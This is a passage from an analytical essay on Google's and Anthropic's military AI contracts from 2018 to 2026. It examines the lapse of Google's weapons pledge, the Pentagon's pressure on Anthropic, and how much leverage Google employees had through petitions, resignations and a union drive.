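Google did pull out of one military project in this period, a $100 million Pentagon contest to create technology for directing swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal had advanced, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. According to The Next Web, Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

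Turner, who is mostly critical of Google's conduct, concedes that the company has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". The withdrawal also fits the distinction Hassabis and Manyika drew between custom work and general-purpose technology. Google declined to develop control software for drones, and ten weeks later it sold the Pentagon a general model for any lawful use. If Google follows such a rule, it has not published it. When Google left the JEDI contest in 2018, it publicly cited the AI Principles, so people could later hold it to that reason. Citing "resourcing" commits Google to nothing, and it could enter the next contest if the team had more engineers.

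### Why the pledge did not last

The argument that the pledge was never likely to be durable has three premises:

1. Google could change the pledge alone, without notice or anyone else's consent.
2. A promise that its author can change alone lasts only while the author has sufficient reasons to keep it.
3. By 2025 Google's reasons for keeping the pledge had weakened.

The first premise follows from the 2018 text, which contained no procedure for revision. The second is close to a truism, and is empty if any motive can count as a reason. It is informative only if an observer could have named the reasons in 2018. At that time, thousands of Google employees were protesting, the company had a reputation to repair, and it had fairly little military revenue to lose because it lacked the security clearances for JEDI.

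By 2025 the Pentagon wanted to buy the models Google was spending most heavily to develop, and several rivals were ready to sell theirs. Hassabis thought the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. Employees were also in a weaker position. This is only circumstantial evidence for the third premise, because Google has never said that it dropped the pledge to win contracts, and the July 2025 award came five months after the change.

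The pledge did influence Google's decisions while it was easy to keep. It stood for more than six and a half years, and Turner credits it with making Google drop a $10 billion bid, though Google might well have lost that bid anyway. That influence has some value, but a pledge is durable only if it still holds once it becomes hard to keep.

Google removed every outright prohibition at once, in a post that never mentioned weapons. Defenders of the change can also say that circumstances changed and that a sensible company revises its rules, and they are right that a promise about a fast-moving technology should not bind forever. But Google could have responded to new dangers with a narrower revision, such as an exception for defensive systems or for democratic governments, and explained what had changed.

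A third reply is that Google still reviews its projects. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews before each launch and a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members that advises on the long-term risks of advanced AI. These reviews mostly concern whether a model or product is safe to release, not whether Google should sell it to a particular army. The drone contest is better evidence, since a review apparently stopped a military project there. But when reviewers apply a balancing test, executives who weigh the same facts differently can overrule them, and neither group would be breaking a published rule.

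### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic wrote its limits into its contract with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could not lawfully ignore them. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, but it refused on 26 February.

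On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic's refusal shows that companies don't always abandon their limits under pressure, but its consequences made such limits look riskier to other companies. By the time Google signed, it had watched the government punish a competitor for two months. As Nolan notes, Google could argue that refusing the same language carried serious legal and business risks.

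Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI out of the uses it objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to companies with looser terms. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts and independent auditors, and eventually legislation. Anthropic's experience especially supports the case for legislation, since a contract protects a supplier's limits only as long as the customer is willing to sign it.

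Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked the government's wider campaign, which had included telling contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

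On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Google's promise to adjust its filters on request removes a similar fear. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

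## What power Google's employees had in 2018 and in 2026

In the spring of 2026, while the government was punishing Anthropic, hundreds of Google employees asked their executives to refuse the same terms, but Google accepted them. Current and former staff told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that the leverage they had used against Project Maven had weakened. They were partly right, but some parts of it had weakened much more than others.

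### The parts of employee leverage

In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at the laboratory describes leverage as "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that they stop being worthwhile. As a rough rule, management gives way when

p × C > B + R

C is the harm staff would do by carrying out their threat, and p is management's estimate of the probability that they will. B is what the company expects to gain from the project, and R is the harm it expects if it refuses.

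Protesters who are hard to replace raise C, and good organisation raises p. The value of the contract makes up most of B, and threats from the government make up most of R. If rivals do the same work, the company attracts less blame and objectors have fewer places to go, so C falls. If rivals would take a contract the company refused, refusing it means losing ground to them, so B rises. The rule leaves out executives' own convictions, but it shows that employees' leverage can fall even when they are as valuable as ever.

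| Part of leverage | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the protesters | Hard, with dozens of senior engineers among them | Easier for most staff after years of layoffs, still very hard for leading AI researchers |
| Organising | Open internal forums, and managers who debated Maven in front of staff | Fewer forums, and many staff unaware of the deal, but a union drive in London |
| Signatures | About 4,000, or 4–5% of staff | 600 to 1,000, or 0.3–0.5% of staff |
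| Value of the work | $15 million for Google's share of Maven, and a chance at JEDI, worth up to $10 billion | Undisclosed for the classified agreement; up to $200 million for the July 2025 contract |
| Rivals | Amazon and Microsoft already sold to the Pentagon | OpenAI and xAI signed similar terms before Google, and only Anthropic refused |
| Government threats | Loss of future contracts | Designation as a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic |

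The percentages are based on the headcount of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had 80,110 employees at the end of 2017 and 98,771 at the end of 2018. It had 190,820 at the end of 2025, according to a copy of its results from the stockbroker James Sharp. By these headcounts, the share of staff who signed in 2026 was at most one-seventh of the share in 2018.

That overstates the loss of support, because the 2018 letter circulated for weeks and the 2026 letter had only days before Google signed the agreement. Staff could still gather signatures. In July 2026 union leaders gave Sundar Pichai a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is about 2.4 per cent of the workforce. Employees may have cared more about their jobs than about the Pentagon, felt safer signing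 this petition, or had more time to sign it.

The Pentagon money at stake changed less between 2018 and 2026 than the number of employee signatures did. Google could have afforded to refuse the money, since even $200 million is less than 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's $113.8 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The possible punishment for refusing had grown most.

### Protests between 2019 and 2025

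Google's employees kept protesting after Maven, with little success. The sharpest confrontation concerned Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the protesters' count, about 50 in all. Unlike signing a letter, occupying an office disrupts work, so the dismissals do not prove that Google would have punished employees in 2024 for signing a letter like the one against Maven. But they made protest look more dangerous, and the contract continued.

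The Google DeepMind workers' letter of the following month was a much milder form of protest, but it failed too.

When Google removed the pledge in February 2025, staff did not protest on the scale of 2018. Some turned to a union instead. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, dates the start of the union drive to that month. In May 2026, a week after the classified agreement, the workers asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

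The CWU said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had voted for the bid. Without a membership figure, this is weak evidence of support across the laboratory, and Google pointed out that staff as a whole had not voted. After talks over voluntary recognition failed, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. The union would represent about 1,000 staff according to Bot Mutiny, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

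Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers say employees can bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which projects the company takes on. The argument is serious because Britain's statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The union could still use the ballot to show how many staff object, and could organise them more easily afterwards.

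### Turner's attempt to use one person's leverage

While he was still at Google DeepMind, Alex Turner thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, and he expected little from sit-ins or strikes. He reasoned that AI laboratories depend on a few people who are extremely hard to replace, so ten of them, or perhaps just one, might sway Pichai where hundreds of signatures could not.

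He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had joined Google as its 30th employee and had written some of its most important software. He had also signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, which Turner thought would oblige Dean to leave if Google sold its AI to the military without restrictions.

Relying on one person also avoided a problem with coalitions. If several senior people threatened to resign together, Pichai could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. The others would then doubt that leaving would achieve anything, and the threat would collapse. Turner still wanted Dean to feel supported, so he arranged for other senior employees to back Dean if he acted.

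The campaign took about two months:

- In late February 2026 Turner organised a petition to Dean, which about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research signed. It sought limits similar to Anthropic's. Turner later thought this too modest, because the surveillance limit protected only Americans.
- On 9 March Dean and other Google employees signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind.
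- On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that he head a new body to review contracts. Dean did not take up the idea.
- On 1 April Turner sent his 25-page plan to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to two senior policy staff. They referred him to junior colleagues, who said an answer would take months.
- In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Google signed the agreement on 27 April, and Turner heard about it that night from a group chat.

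Turner's plan called for a review body without a veto. Dean would have appointed the body, and Google's cloud division would have held two of its seven seats. It would have advised Dean and Pichai privately and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Once a year, executives would have had to tell all AI staff about any decisions to overrule it. Google could have dissolved the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches. The plan was meant to make it much harder for Google to retreat quietly from its pledges, as it did in February 2025.

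### Why the attempt failed

Turner's explanation is that Dean did not use his leverage. He guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, since the agreement would contain at least some binding limits if he had. Turner also thinks fear of the Trump administration kept senior people quiet.

This is one participant's account, and it depends on conversations that Turner did not witness. He keeps the details of the lunch private. The contract is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his own proposal. A threat from Dean might therefore have led Pichai either to abandon the deal or to sign it and accept the loss. If Pichai had signed, the contract would have the same terms it has now. Still, OpenAI seems to have obtained some protection against domestic surveillance, so binding terms were possible. Their absence from Google's contract is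 modest evidence that nobody with much influence insisted on them.

Events in August gave some support to the other half of his theory, that a few people matter enormously. Dean left to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments, and three other leading Google researchers joined him. At about the same time, Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The company was worth about $3.5 trillion, so the fall amounted to some $175 billion, hundreds of times the value of the July 2025 contract. Investors were reacting to more than one piece of news, and share prices often recover, so the figure does not measure what Dean alone was worth. But the size of the fall makes it hard to believe that Pichai would have ignored a threat from him.

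No public evidence links Dean's departure to the classified agreement. Turner, who had criticised Dean for staying, praised him for honouring his pledge but acknowledged that his reason for leaving was unknown. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the agreement, too late to affect the decision.

The Maven protest also only partly fits Turner's theory. The nine cloud engineers who refused to build the air gap showed how much a small group can do when management needs its skills. But it took thousands of others to turn a dispute inside the cloud division into a public embarrassment. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, disagrees with Turner about strikes. She told Steinhorn that AI models need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". No strike at Google has yet been large enough to show whether she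 is right.

### Has the leverage gone?

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, gives two reasons to think most employees now have much less power: layoffs and cost-cutting have made tech workers easier to intimidate, and companies hope AI will replace some of their engineers. Google also learned from the protest. She told Beatrice Nolan that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so it "is harder to organize internally now."

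Later accounts support her. A Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the classified agreement because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. Management sent staff a memo saying that it "proudly" worked with the military. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused Liguori's request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. When she posted news articles in internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy on aggressive language.

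Fewer people are known to have resigned in 2026 than in 2018, when about a dozen left over Maven. When Turner published his account in the summer of 2026, he knew of only one other person who had quit over the classified agreement: René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, followed in October. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which reproduces much of a BBC report, others were also leaving. One employee who stayed told the BBC that plenty of people at the start of their careers could fill the empty posts.

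The best evidence against the claim is a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest. The court brief added to their doubts, and some in the administration feared that Google would sign and then "bow out again". The employees' protest thus still hurt Google eight years later, because a customer remembered it.

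But the customer's distrust did not stop the agreement, which Google signed less than six weeks later. It may even have worked against the employees by giving Google a reason to prove its reliability. Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI did, though no document shows that it did so for this reason. Protest can clearly make a customer wary of a company without making the company more cautious.

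Employees have also won a concession since then, though it required Google to give up less. Their contracts barred them from ever disparaging the company, even after they left. Liguori broke that rule when she resigned, and colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and protested. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google agreed to drop post-employment restrictions for new hires. According to Breese, Google then told its British staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

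That concession suggests that employees have less leverage than before, but still some. Google gave way where refusing would have brought bad publicity and agreeing required it to give up almost nothing. Another recent gain owes more to Parliament than to employees' leverage. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but only after a new law gave unions a right of access.

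### Maven after Google left

The employees' greatest success did not stop Project Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company with close ties to the military, became its main supplier. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video with other intelligence. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. If it spends it all, that is about $250 million a year, the amount Google's sales team forecast in 2017.

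The military also came to use the software for more than sorting video. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The protesters had been right about where the programme was heading. Google's departure did not change that direction, and although it may have slowed the work for a time, there is little evidence that it did.

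Whether the protest succeeded therefore depends on its aim. For several years after 2018, Google did much less military business than it might have. Employees who wanted no part in drone strikes got what they asked for, but the protest probably did not reduce the number of strikes. That would have required staff at several companies to refuse together, or the government to change its policy.

### Staying or resigning

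Hassabis has made the best-known case for staying. When he sold DeepMind to Google, he wanted safety guarantees that did not depend on trust. He later told his biographer that he had chosen to build trust instead and keep a seat "at the table" so he could help decide safety questions as they arose.

The case for staying is stronger for less famous employees. They can resign only once, but if they stay they can influence many decisions, including some that outsiders never hear about. Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, and such reviews need people willing to object. If the objectors all leave, Google may replace them with people who object less. A union also needs members who still work there. Liguori saw value in fighting from inside, and she took part in the union drive before she left.

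Turner replies that Hassabis had a say in all of these contracts, and that the classified agreement still gave no binding concession to employees who raised ethical concerns. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. This is a strong reply to a chief executive who says his presence protects the company's values, because some sign of that protection should be visible, but it is a weaker reply to a reviewer who stops one project in ten.

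Resigning lets people stop contributing to work they think is wrong and frees them to describe it. Liguori had spent months raising Nimbus with her colleagues without success. Within weeks of her public resignation, Google had changed its position on the gag clause, though not on the military contracts. Turner also argues that if people promise never to support autonomous weapons and then stay while their employer sells AI to the military without binding limits, everyone learns that such promises are easy to break. He thinks signatories should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say they no longer hold it, or leave.

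The few employees whom Google could hardly replace have the most influence if they stay but let management know, before it signs a contract, what would make them leave. Most employees cannot make that threat alone. The right to refuse particular projects, which the DeepMind workers want their union to negotiate, would let them withhold their work without giving up their jobs.
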